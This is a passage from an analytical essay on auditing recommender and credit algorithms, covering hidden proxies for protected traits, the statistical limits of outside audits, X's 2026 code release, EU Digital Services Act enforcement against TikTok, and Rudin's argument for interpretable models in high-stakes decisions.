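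If rankings do change whom people follow, they also change the chronological feed, and audits that use that feed as a baseline could understate the ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues used this baseline, and acknowledge that Twitter's ranking may already have influenced it.

These studies are good evidence for the black-box position. Gauthier and colleagues measured a change in people's opinions without knowing how X's model represents politics, or whether it does at all. But they had to know that politics was worth asking about. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) relied even more directly on human categories. For a week, a browser extension moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down in people's own X feeds. The researchers first had to define eight kinds of such posts and build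 a classifier that recognised them about as accurately as trained people.

### Proxies for a protected trait

Discrimination is the easiest harm to look for by category, because the law lists the protected traits. A credit model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can still use a proxy for it, such as postcode.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) gives a formal definition. It breaks a program down into its intermediate calculations and looks for one whose result meets two conditions:

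1. It is strongly associated with the protected trait.
2. It has a causal influence on the program's output.

Both conditions are necessary. If a model calculates something closely associated with ethnicity but doesn't use it, nobody is affected. And any useful feature influences the output, including those unrelated to ethnicity.

The definition covers intermediate results as well as inputs because inputs that are harmless on their own can together form a proxy. Suppose a population consists of four equally large sets of people.

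| Shops at night | Rents | Belongs to the protected group |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Half of the night shoppers belong to the protected group, as do half of the day shoppers, half of the renters and half of the owners. An auditor who checks each input separately will find no association with the group. But a unit that is active when a customer shops at night or rents, but not both, identifies the group perfectly. An investigator can measure the unit's influence by randomising its value, as Datta and colleagues did with film features.

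Some alternatives would miss this. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that one common approach looks for the direct influence of the protected trait, which works only if the trait is one of the model's inputs. Another approach limits how strongly the inputs are associated with the trait. This also limits how strongly the outcome is associated with the trait, whatever the model does, but in the example the approach would have to consider both inputs together.

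An outside auditor who knows which applicants belong to the group can detect the effect by comparing approval rates, without finding the unit. But the difference doesn't show which calculation caused it, and the lender may say it reflects income or debt. Finding the proxy requires access to the model's internal calculations.

### Why deleting a trait doesn't delete the information

Deleting sensitive traits from a company's data may not solve the problem, because the remaining data may still reveal them. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed this in 2013 with Facebook Likes. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they took a table showing which of about 55,000 Likes each user had given and reduced it to 100 components by singular value decomposition, which also orders the dimensions in matrix factorisation. They then predicted users' traits from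 the components.

*Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the researchers, with a sample of more than 58,000 users, could predict sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes in more than 80% of cases. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43. At a correlation of 0.40, the predictions account for only 16% of the variation between people.

Facebook Likes also help predict income. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between their incomes and predictions from their Likes and status updates. Adding these data improved the predictions even when the model already included a range of socio-demographic information.

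Likes can together reveal someone's group even when each one reveals little. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each of 100 Likes is given by 55% of one group and 45% of the other. Guessing someone's group from one Like is right 55% of the time. If the Likes are otherwise independent, people in the first group average 55 Likes and people in the second average 45, with a standard deviation of about 5 in each group. Guessing that anyone with more than 50 belongs to the first group is right about 84% of the time. Deleting 20 of the 100 Likes only reduces this to about 82%.

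Real Likes aren't independent, so accuracy would rise more slowly. Still, the example shows why a company would have to delete a lot of behavioural data to hide the trait, and would lose much of what makes its recommendations good. A recommender that compresses behaviour into latent factors may infer ethnicity or income without being designed to, if they help to predict clicks, as the political direction in the X reconstruction and the gender-associated units in the fashion study suggest.

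Deleting the trait also makes an audit harder. If a lender doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity, nobody can use its records alone to compare approval rates between ethnic groups.

### Choosing whom to compare

The biggest limit on outside testing is that an auditor has to choose which groups to compare, and an average can hide large differences between groups. In the 24 days from the 2024 American election, Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, 80 for each of 14 personas, and recorded more than 200,000 posts. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the personalised feed than in the chronological one. They were 80% more common for accounts with left-leaning personas, but there was no significant difference for right-leaning ones.

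Changing the profile details gave a similar result. Each persona had 20 accounts with a standard profile, 20 with a different age, 20 with a different gender and 20 with a different location. Averaged over all personas, none of the changes had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers estimated the effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero.

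Changing the apparent gender of an account may increase left-leaning posts for one persona and reduce them for another, so that the average shows no effect. Morosini and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, because 20 accounts per profile are too few to trust any single estimate. They also can't confirm that X inferred gender from the account names. Gauthier and colleagues studied people rather than test accounts. Their results suggest that the feed mainly influenced Republicans and independents, but they write that their sample was also too small to test such differences reliably.

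The arithmetic soon becomes impossible. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone rents, has children or lives in a city, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference of two percentage points between two groups when approval rates are around 50%. The number of people required in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 9,800

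The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Filling every group would take about 10 billion people, more than the world's population.

Even with enough people, about a million tests at the 5% level would produce about 52,000 false alarms. Making the tests strict enough to avoid nearly all of them raises the number of people needed to about 50,000 per group. Test accounts don't solve the problem, because 20 for each combination would come to about 21 million.

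An auditor could test only pairs of attributes, which define just 760 groups, a manageable number with a large dataset. An auditor could also use half of the data to search for the group with the worst results and then test only that group on the other half, which greatly reduces the number of false alarms. However, the search works only if the group is large enough to detect and the auditor's data contain the attributes that define it.

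### Groups that have no name

A learned concept may single out people whom no recorded attribute describes. Imagine a credit model with a unit that combines 200 weighted signals from applicants' phones and shopping. The unit is active for 1% of applicants and lowers their approval rate from 60% to 40%. If it is active equally often for men and women, both have an approval rate of 59.8%. An audit by sex finds no difference, and neither does an audit by ethnicity, age or any other trait unrelated to the unit. Yet among a million applicants, the lender would refuse 2,000 people whom it would have accepted without the unit.

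Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that the law should protect people in groups like this. Anti-discrimination law protects people on particular grounds, such as sex or ethnicity, and the groups that algorithms form often don't match any of them. Wachter examines how the European Court of Justice treats protected grounds and considers three ways in which existing law might cover algorithmic groups. None of them directly succeeds. She therefore proposes a new theory of harm, which holds that such groups act in practice like traits people can't change. She calls this "artificial immutability" and traces it to five sources:

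- opacity
- vagueness
- instability
- involuntariness and invisibility
- the lack of a social concept

The applicants in the example face most of these. They don't know that the unit exists or that it is active for them, and nobody asked whether they wanted to belong to its group. They can't leave the group on purpose because they don't know what puts them in it, and retraining may change its membership anyway. They also have no word they could use to find each other or to describe what they have in common. In these respects, they are worse off than someone who knows that a lender has penalised her for her age.

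But the proposal could cover far too much. Every credit model is meant to sort people into groups and refuse some of them. If every such group had legal protection, a lender might have to justify every pattern its model uses, including those that correctly identify people who won't repay. The law would need some way to separate unfair groupings from useful ones, and it couldn't rely on whether a grouping has a name, because a nameless pattern may predict default much better than a familiar one such as postcode.

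Another difficulty is that discrimination law exists partly because of history. Women and ethnic minorities have faced exclusion in work, housing and credit for generations, and the people for whom one lender's unit is active have not. A supporter of Wachter's view could reply that if many lenders bought scores from the same company, the same 1% might be refused everywhere without ever learning why. That seems fairly similar to traditional discrimination, but the resemblance is weaker if only one lender among dozens refuses them.

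Discrimination against an unnamed group would also be hard to prove. Someone who claims sex discrimination can compare the treatment of men and women, but a member of an unnamed group has no obvious comparison. A right to protection would be of little use to her unless someone could identify the group, and an outside auditor probably couldn't. Rules that apply to everyone, such as a duty to show that a model's errors don't fall heavily on any identifiable cluster of applicants, might help more people and wouldn't require a new protected ground.

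### Changing systems and missing data

An audit describes a system as it was during the test. Twitter used the differences between the two groups in its experiment to improve its ranking, so the system Huszár and colleagues measured in 2020 was not the one the experiment started with. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. They collected their data in 2023 and published in February 2026, around the time X's engineers announced that they had removed every hand-engineered feature from the system.

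Stravato Emes (2026) writes in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* that regulatory enforcement takes one to three years, by which time the system that researchers studied may no longer exist. She cites an analysis of a TikTok audit in which the auditors couldn't verify whether the company had modified its system during the evaluation. Small differences in method, such as session length or which videos an account watches first, can also lead researchers to different conclusions about the same platform.

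Repeated audits are the obvious remedy. Studies of Twitter and X in 2020, 2023 and 2024 all found that the personalised feed favoured right-leaning content in some way, even though the company's owner and algorithm changed. The three research teams used different methods and definitions, so their figures aren't comparable, but their agreement is more convincing than any single result.

Platforms also provide data to researchers directly, through research interfaces that let them request posts and statistics. Stravato Emes summarises several studies of what is missing:

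| Gap | Size |
|---|---|
| Content in Instagram's Explore feed that the interface omits | About 50% |
| Videos in TikTok's For You feed that the interface omits | 25% |
| Contextual metadata that some interfaces filter out | Up to 83% |
| Posts that become unavailable within weeks | 17.7% to 23.3% |

The coverage also favours English-speaking male creators. Such gaps matter most when the missing items differ from the rest. Suppose an interface omits a quarter of all videos, and dieting videos make up 4% of those it provides but 20% of those it omits. The true share is then 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%, twice what the researcher would report.

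Donated TikTok records also leave out the videos. People who request their data receive a list of links with times, and once the links expire, nobody can tell what they watched. Even a complete record wouldn't show why someone watched a video or how it affected them. In Stravato Emes's example, a log shows a series of body-image videos at 11 pm, but not whether the viewer was looking for them or whether they caused any distress. She suggests asking users to report briefly on their mood several times a day, so that researchers can compare the reports with what the platform showed. This would provide evidence of harm that no platform data contain, though a fall in mood after a series of videos wouldn't prove that the videos caused it.

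### How much outside access can establish

Morosini and colleagues use black-box access themselves, but accept that it makes strong claims about a system hard to establish. One reason is the number of possible inputs. Their accounts could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. With these four reactions, ten posts allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different histories, which is also the number of groups that 20 yes-or-no attributes define. A real user reacts to thousands of posts, and each reaction can change what comes next. No auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of these histories, so a harmful pattern could easily be among the untested ones. A system may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

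Tests of outcomes don't require a theory of the model. If random assignment to a feed changes people's opinions, that finding holds even if researchers are wrong about how the ranking works. Interpretability findings are not yet as secure, because a convincing label for a unit may still be incomplete. An auditor who wants to know whether a feed harms teenagers should probably start by measuring its effects on them.

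This reply holds when someone has thought to measure the harm and compare the groups involved. It doesn't help with the 1% of applicants in the credit example, because an outside auditor has no reason to group them. An auditor who could see the model's internal numbers could try to find such groups. For each unit, the auditor could group the applicants for whom it is most active and compare their approval rate and errors with everyone else's. The auditor wouldn't need to name the unit, and a model with 1,000 units would give 1,000 groups to test instead of a million.

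## Audits with access to code, documents and data

An auditor who wants to compare applicants unit by unit needs the credit model's learned weights and the records of real applicants. Few outsiders get both. They are more likely to get some documents, a copy of the code or a sample of the data, and each helps answer different questions about a learned concept.

### Five levels of access

An earlier example was a unit in a video recommender that is active for restless people on their phones around midnight. The table shows what an auditor could learn about this unit from each level of access.

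| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Which signals the company collects, what it trains the model to predict and which harms it has looked for | Whether the unit exists |
| Code | Whether the hour, the device and recent skips can reach the model, and what happens to its predictions afterwards | Whether training combined these signals |
| Learned weights | How the unit responds to any input the auditor supplies, and how scores change without it | How often real sessions activate it |
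| Training data and logs | Which patterns the model could have learned, what people saw and what they did next | Which of those patterns the model uses |
| Live experiments | What happens to real people when the company changes a signal or switches off the unit | What the unit responds to |

The levels of access work best together. Learned weights are just a very long list of numbers without the code that runs them, and an auditor who has both still needs realistic inputs for the model.

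An auditor with the model's weights, its code and logs of a million sessions could run the model on every session and might find a particular unit active in 20,000 of them. She could then rerun those sessions with the unit set to zero and find that the first recommended video changes in 3,000. This would show that the unit affects the first recommendation in 0.3% of all sessions, and in 15% of those where it is active, even if she couldn't name what it represents. If no recommendations changed, she would learn less, because the model might also store the same pattern elsewhere.

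The logs can't show what the 3,000 viewers would have done if they had been recommended the other video. To find out whether they would have gone to bed earlier, the company would have to switch the unit off for randomly chosen users.

Training data are a poor substitute for the model's weights, because a model the auditor trains on the same data may learn different concepts. Her model might use "charging" where the company's model uses the combination of hour, phone and restlessness.

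### What X published in 2026

X is a good test of how much auditors can learn from access to code. On 10 January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to do so again every four weeks with notes explaining what had changed. X published the first release on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

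SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok language models, hosts the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Copies that other users made show how X's documentation (2026) changed between January and 15 May.

| Part of the system | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Code for retrieval and ranking | Yes, in separate scripts | Yes, with one script that runs both |
| A trained model | No | A small one |
| Programs that classify posts, for example as spam | No | Yes |
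| Code that places advertisements in the feed | No | Yes |
| Formula that combines the predictions | Yes | Yes |
| Values of the weights in that formula | Not in the documentation | Not in the documentation |
| Learned weights of the model that X runs | No | No |
| Records the model learned from | No | No |

Musk had promised the advertising code for January, but the documentation lists it as added in May. The documentation also lists only one update in the first 16 weeks, whereas a four-week schedule would have produced four.

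According to the trade publication Social Media Today, Musk made a similar promise in 2023 to keep an earlier release up to date, but X never updated it. The second claim is slightly overstated, since Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions one early change to the published scoring weights.

### A container for concepts

In its documentation, X claims to have eliminated every hand-engineered feature, but it later limits the claim to features that measure "content relevance". The system still uses rules written by people to remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked accounts, to lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and to adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. An auditor can read each of these rules and work out what it does.

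In X's system, relevance scores come from a transformer that takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares. The code specifies the transformer's layers and the order of its calculations, and would be the same whether the model had learned to favour cooking, anger or a pattern with no name. Someone who read the code for Facebook's 2010 formula could find the rule that put photos above text, but any equivalent preference in X's system is in the learned weights.

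The code answers some questions about what the model could have learned. The May documentation lists the user's IP address and the topics they follow among the data the system loads for each request. An IP address can reveal roughly where someone is, so an auditor looking for a proxy for nationality would learn that this information is available to the system. The list doesn't show whether the ranking model uses it.

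The model also scores each post without access to the other candidates, so an auditor who had the weights could delete one item from a user's history, score the same post again and know that the deletion caused the whole difference. The post's final position is harder to test this way, because the rule about repeated authors makes it depend on the other posts in the feed.

X's method of storing embeddings makes them harder to interpret. It uses several hash functions to convert the identifier of each post or user into row numbers in a table. Such tables usually have fewer rows than there are identifiers, so unrelated items share a row. With 100,000 posts and 1,000 rows, for instance, about 100 posts share each row. If a second hash function gives every post another row, there are a million possible pairs, and about 90% of the posts get a pair that no other post has. The model can then distinguish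 most posts, but an investigator who examined a single row would be looking at a mixture of about 100 unrelated posts.

The trained model that X added in May has embeddings of 256 numbers and two layers. Machine Learning At Scale, an engineering newsletter, calls it a toy and guesses that the real one is about ten times larger in every respect. Anyone can run the released model on a sample collection of sports posts and check, for example, that it scores each post separately.

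Researchers could also practise on the small model by training a sparse autoencoder on its embeddings. The results would be weak evidence about X's feed, because the model may have been too small to have learned the concept an auditor is worried about. *Phoenix*, the documentation for the part of the system that retrieves and ranks posts, describes the code as an example "representative of the model used internally", with some exceptions.

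Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code will bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts is unclear. Morosini and colleagues object more specifically that the weights and production data are missing. Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to find out what the model has learned. The release is more useful for checking narrower claims, such as whether X still filters out posts by accounts a user has muted, although outsiders have to trust that X runs the code it published.

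### Working through the scoring formula

X's published formula, like Facebook's 2018 formula, is a weighted sum of predicted probabilities. It covers 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and following the author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them gets a lower score.

An example with two posts and two actions shows how much depends on the weights.

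| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a like and a reply both count 1 | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Post A comes first if likes and replies have equal weights, and post B comes first if replies count ten times as much as likes. A leads by 0.05 on likes and trails by 0.04 on replies, so the order changes once a reply is worth more than 0.05 ÷ 0.04 = 1.25 likes. Someone who knows the formula and all four probabilities, but not the weights, can't say which post the user will see first.

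Rare actions can also decide the order. If the user has a 0.2% chance of reporting post B, and a report has a weight of −200, B loses 0.4 points and its score in the last column falls to 0.25, below A's.

Twitter published its scoring weights in 2023. A predicted "not interested" response counted heavily against a tweet, which the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed because people could improve their feeds by giving negative feedback. The Institute also warned that platforms change such weights frequently, so a published table is soon out of date, and that people can use the information to game the ranking.

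Scoring weights are worth knowing because they show what a company has chosen to promote, and people can argue about that choice without understanding the model. But the weights don't explain the model's predicted probabilities. If X told a user that post B came first because replies count ten times as much as likes and she had a 6% chance of replying, she would probably ask why it was 6%. She may often answer strangers' questions or argue about politics late at night. The prediction may also come from 200 small signals that don't form a pattern she would recognise.

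The formula also counts a furious reply the same as a friendly one. This may partly explain why X's algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest", as Stanford HAI reported in August 2026.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

X chose what to publish, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on the duties of online platforms, requires companies to give access to users, auditors, researchers and regulators. Article 27 covers most platforms except small ones. Articles 37, 38 and 40 apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include X and TikTok.

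Article 27 requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in plain language in its terms and conditions. The platform must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing them.

This duty suits a system with a few hand-written rules. Facebook could have met it in 2010 by listing affinity, item type and item age. For a system like X's, "your history of likes, replies and shares" would be a true and intelligible answer, but it covers nearly everything the model might have learned about a person. Nobody at the company chose the unit for restless people at midnight as a parameter, and a company could omit it in good faith because nobody there knew about it.

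Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system to work without profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Of the four duties, only this one lets users avoid learned concepts about themselves altogether, because a feed without profiling can't use them. The feed can still use learned concepts about videos, since the article doesn't prohibit machine learning.

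A Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalisation, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). Article 38 therefore currently protects very few people, though the figure doesn't show whether the other users prefer the personalised feed, dislike the alternative or have never heard of it.

Under Article 40, regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request data to study risks to society, and a wider group can use data that are already public. A company can explain its system's logic fully and truthfully by describing how it trains and combines its predictions, but that explanation would leave out any learned concept that the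 company has never looked for and so can't explain.

### Independent audits and the fine on X

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor assesses whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

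These audits assess compliance with the law. A positive opinion on Article 27 means that the platform has described its main parameters properly, not that the ranking is harmless or that anyone has examined what the model learned.

The meaning of an audit opinion also depends on the method behind it. If a platform named viewing time as its most important signal, three auditors might give the same opinion on that claim from different evidence. One might interview the engineers and read their design documents, and would know only that the engineers say so. Another might find viewing time among the inputs in the code, and would know only that the model receives the signal. A third might take 10,000 recorded histories, change the viewing times and run the model again, then do the same with likes. If the first recommended video changed in 40% of cases for viewing time and 15% for likes, the third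 auditor would have evidence that viewing time matters more than likes.

Even the third method could miss a learned concept that responds only when several signals change together.

Regulators have spent much of their effort on getting researchers any data at all. On 24 October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, were failing to give researchers adequate access to data. EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds* reports that Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomed the finding but complained that the case against X had begun in 2023 and still had no final decision.

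Six weeks later, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The decision concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data, not how X ranks posts. Better access to public data would make outside tests easier but reveal nothing about the model's learned weights.

### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. This can damage mental health when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses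 TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, the officials involved knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere that directly challenged an engagement-based feed.

The case rests on a large platform's two other duties under the Act, to assess the risks it creates and to reduce them. A summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, sets out the objections relating to each duty.

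The Commission thinks TikTok didn't adequately assess how its use of engagement signals could draw people into rabbit holes. If someone keeps watching or liking videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. Martin adds that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these issues, but that investigators thought the company hadn't analysed them properly.

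The Commission considers TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective. In its view, TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed don't do enough to reduce how often similar videos appear. The "not interested" button may also not be enough to change a feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users explicitly ask for.

TikTok rejects the findings. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted the platform's architecture. The company also said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. Some of this disagreement is about facts that the right access could settle. For example, someone with TikTok's code and scoring weights could check how much pressing the button counts compared with a minute of viewing.

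Earlier in the same investigation, in February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and automatic playback, also breached the Act. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) lists the evidence as TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, scientific research and interviews with experts. In terms of the earlier table, this is mostly access to documents and data. The list doesn't include an inspection of the model's learned weights.

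The November findings are preliminary, and the European Commission (2026) was still describing the rabbit hole finding that way on 30 November 2026. TikTok can examine the Commission's files, reply in writing and propose changes, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Infobae, citing Politico, reports that this is the fifth time the Commission has accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, so far without a fine. One of those cases, on advertising, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from the company.

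The investigation began on 19 February 2024, more than two and a half years before this finding. Retraining could have changed any unit several times since then, but a complaint about viewing time remains relevant as long as TikTok uses viewing time.

### Remedies that don't require an account of concepts

According to SCL, the Commission suggests four changes to TikTok: relying more on users' explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. TikTok could make all four without finding out whether its model has a concept of dieting or how the model represents it.

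To see how this could work, imagine a simple feed that adds the probabilities of finishing and liking a video and subtracts the probability of pressing "not interested". (TikTok's actual formula is surely more complicated.)

| Video | P(finish) | P(like) | P(not interested) | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Gardening | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

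This user finds dieting videos hard to stop watching but often says she doesn't want them. The feed shows her the dieting video first. Dropping viewing time from the formula or doubling the weight of "not interested" would put the gardening video first without changing the model's predictions. With the doubled weight, dieting scores 0.05 and gardening scores 0.20.

Dropping viewing time altogether would be a drastic change for TikTok. Without it, the recommender could have learned almost nothing from Kaplan and colleagues' cooking account, for example.

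The change would help less with a user who likes dieting videos and never presses the button. If her probability of liking the video is 0.20 and her probability of rejecting it is 0.02, the video's score without viewing time is 0.18, still well ahead of gardening. Her explicit preferences favour the videos that may be harming her. A model trained only on likes could also learn much the same concept of her as one trained on viewing time, since people who watch many dieting videos probably like more of them too.

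Diversifying the feed requires deciding which videos are similar. If TikTok used topic labels, a dieting video labelled "cooking" would count as variety. If it used its model's own embeddings, similarity would depend on how it had trained them, and two dieting videos with different music and pacing might count as dissimilar.

Regular testing could reveal these failures if TikTok tests for the right thing. The Commission has named sadness, isolation and body image, so the company could run accounts that like videos on these topics and count how many more the app recommends. It would have no reason to run a similar test for the bread, train and chess videos that keep restless people awake, because those videos share no topic.

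A test of outcomes could still detect that pattern. IT-Online reports that in February the Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok can get both figures from its logs. If it gave a random half of users a new version of the feed, and their use after midnight rose by 20 minutes compared with the other half, it would know that the new version was keeping people up, even without knowing what the videos had in common.

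## Whether critical uses should require understandable models

Instead of auditing a model that nobody can read, a lender or hospital could use one that people can read from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that critical uses should do so, in roughly three steps:

1. An explanation that someone adds to an opaque model afterwards is not faithful to it.
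2. An interpretable model that is just as accurate often exists.
3. So high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

Here, an interpretable model has a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms. What counts as interpretable depends on the field.

### Explanations added afterwards

Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and its readers can't tell which ones.

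A simple model fitted to an opaque model's outputs may rely on different features, even if it reproduces those outputs perfectly. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history both correlate with race, so the simple model can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

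Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, can look essentially the same for different labels. Rudin gives the example of maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that researchers who tested such maps on medical images found them too unreliable to validate individual decisions.

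Rudin is right that a simple model standing in for an opaque one can misrepresent it, and the impossibility theorems for attributions support a similar conclusion about attribution methods. But a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan with another €200 a month", can leave out most of the model and still be true. Rudin objects that the smallest useful change differs from person to person and may depend on facts outside the data. This makes counterfactuals less helpful but not unfaithful.

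### Where simple models are as accurate

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules that an algorithm called CORELS had learned were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for anyone who is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 factors contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three factors.

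CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. In the earlier credit example, a nameless unit was active for 1% of applicants. A rule about these people could reduce the total error by one point only if the model had been wrong about every one of them, so this setting would almost certainly leave it out. This prevents the short model from singling out a small hidden group unfairly, but it also means the model can't account for a small group whose risk really is different.

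Credit scoring provides further evidence for the second step. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an interpretable model instead. According to Rudin, the two approaches performed equally well on the data, and her group's model won a recognition prize.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Limited data usually allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, which is also why training can be underspecified. If these models are numerous and varied, at least one is probably simple. Rudin presents this as a theory that might hold. The argument also assumes limited data, so it should be less convincing for a platform with billions of records, because that much data can rule out many more models.

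The claim is strongest for structured data with features that already mean something, such as age, debt or number of arrests. But a recommender working from a list of 500 watched videos may identify each video only by an arbitrary number, and someone would have to decide which features describe the videos before anyone could write a short rule.

Images are an intermediate case. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as its throat with that of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they replaced. However, training determines what counts as similar, so two patches that the network matches may not look alike to a person. Pointing at a patch also wouldn't have explained how models recognised race in X-rays after filtering had removed all visible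 anatomy.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that black boxes should not be used for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary". Rudin considers two possible laws. One would ban black boxes for certain decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, which is weaker, would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker law seems easy to justify even for someone who doubts Rudin's wider argument, because companies would have to try interpretable methods and show how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

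### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from an American project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided against using them on patients because a less accurate system had learned a readable rule: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

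Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

Suppose a hospital gives its asthmatic patients intensive care and 8% of them die, though 25% would die without it. Among other patients, 11% die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly ranks asthmatic patients as less likely to die. If the hospital then sends them home because of their low risk scores, they lose the care that kept their risk low, and their risk of death rises to 25%.

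Caruana and colleagues returned to these data with a model that people can inspect one term at a time:

score = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each f_jk is a heat map for a pair of features. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms. It was trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 others to measure how well it ranked patients by risk.

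| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Single terms only | 0.854 |
| Single terms and pairs | 0.858 |

The readable model was the most accurate in the table, although the differences were small. It had learned that asthma lowers risk. A doctor can see this on the graph for asthma and set the term to zero, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk.

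The repair worked because asthma was a named input and doctors already knew it was dangerous. Other terms were harder to judge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, but Caruana and colleagues only suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. If the model had used an embedding of each patient's whole record, the effect of asthma might have been spread over hundreds of numbers, leaving no single graph to correct.

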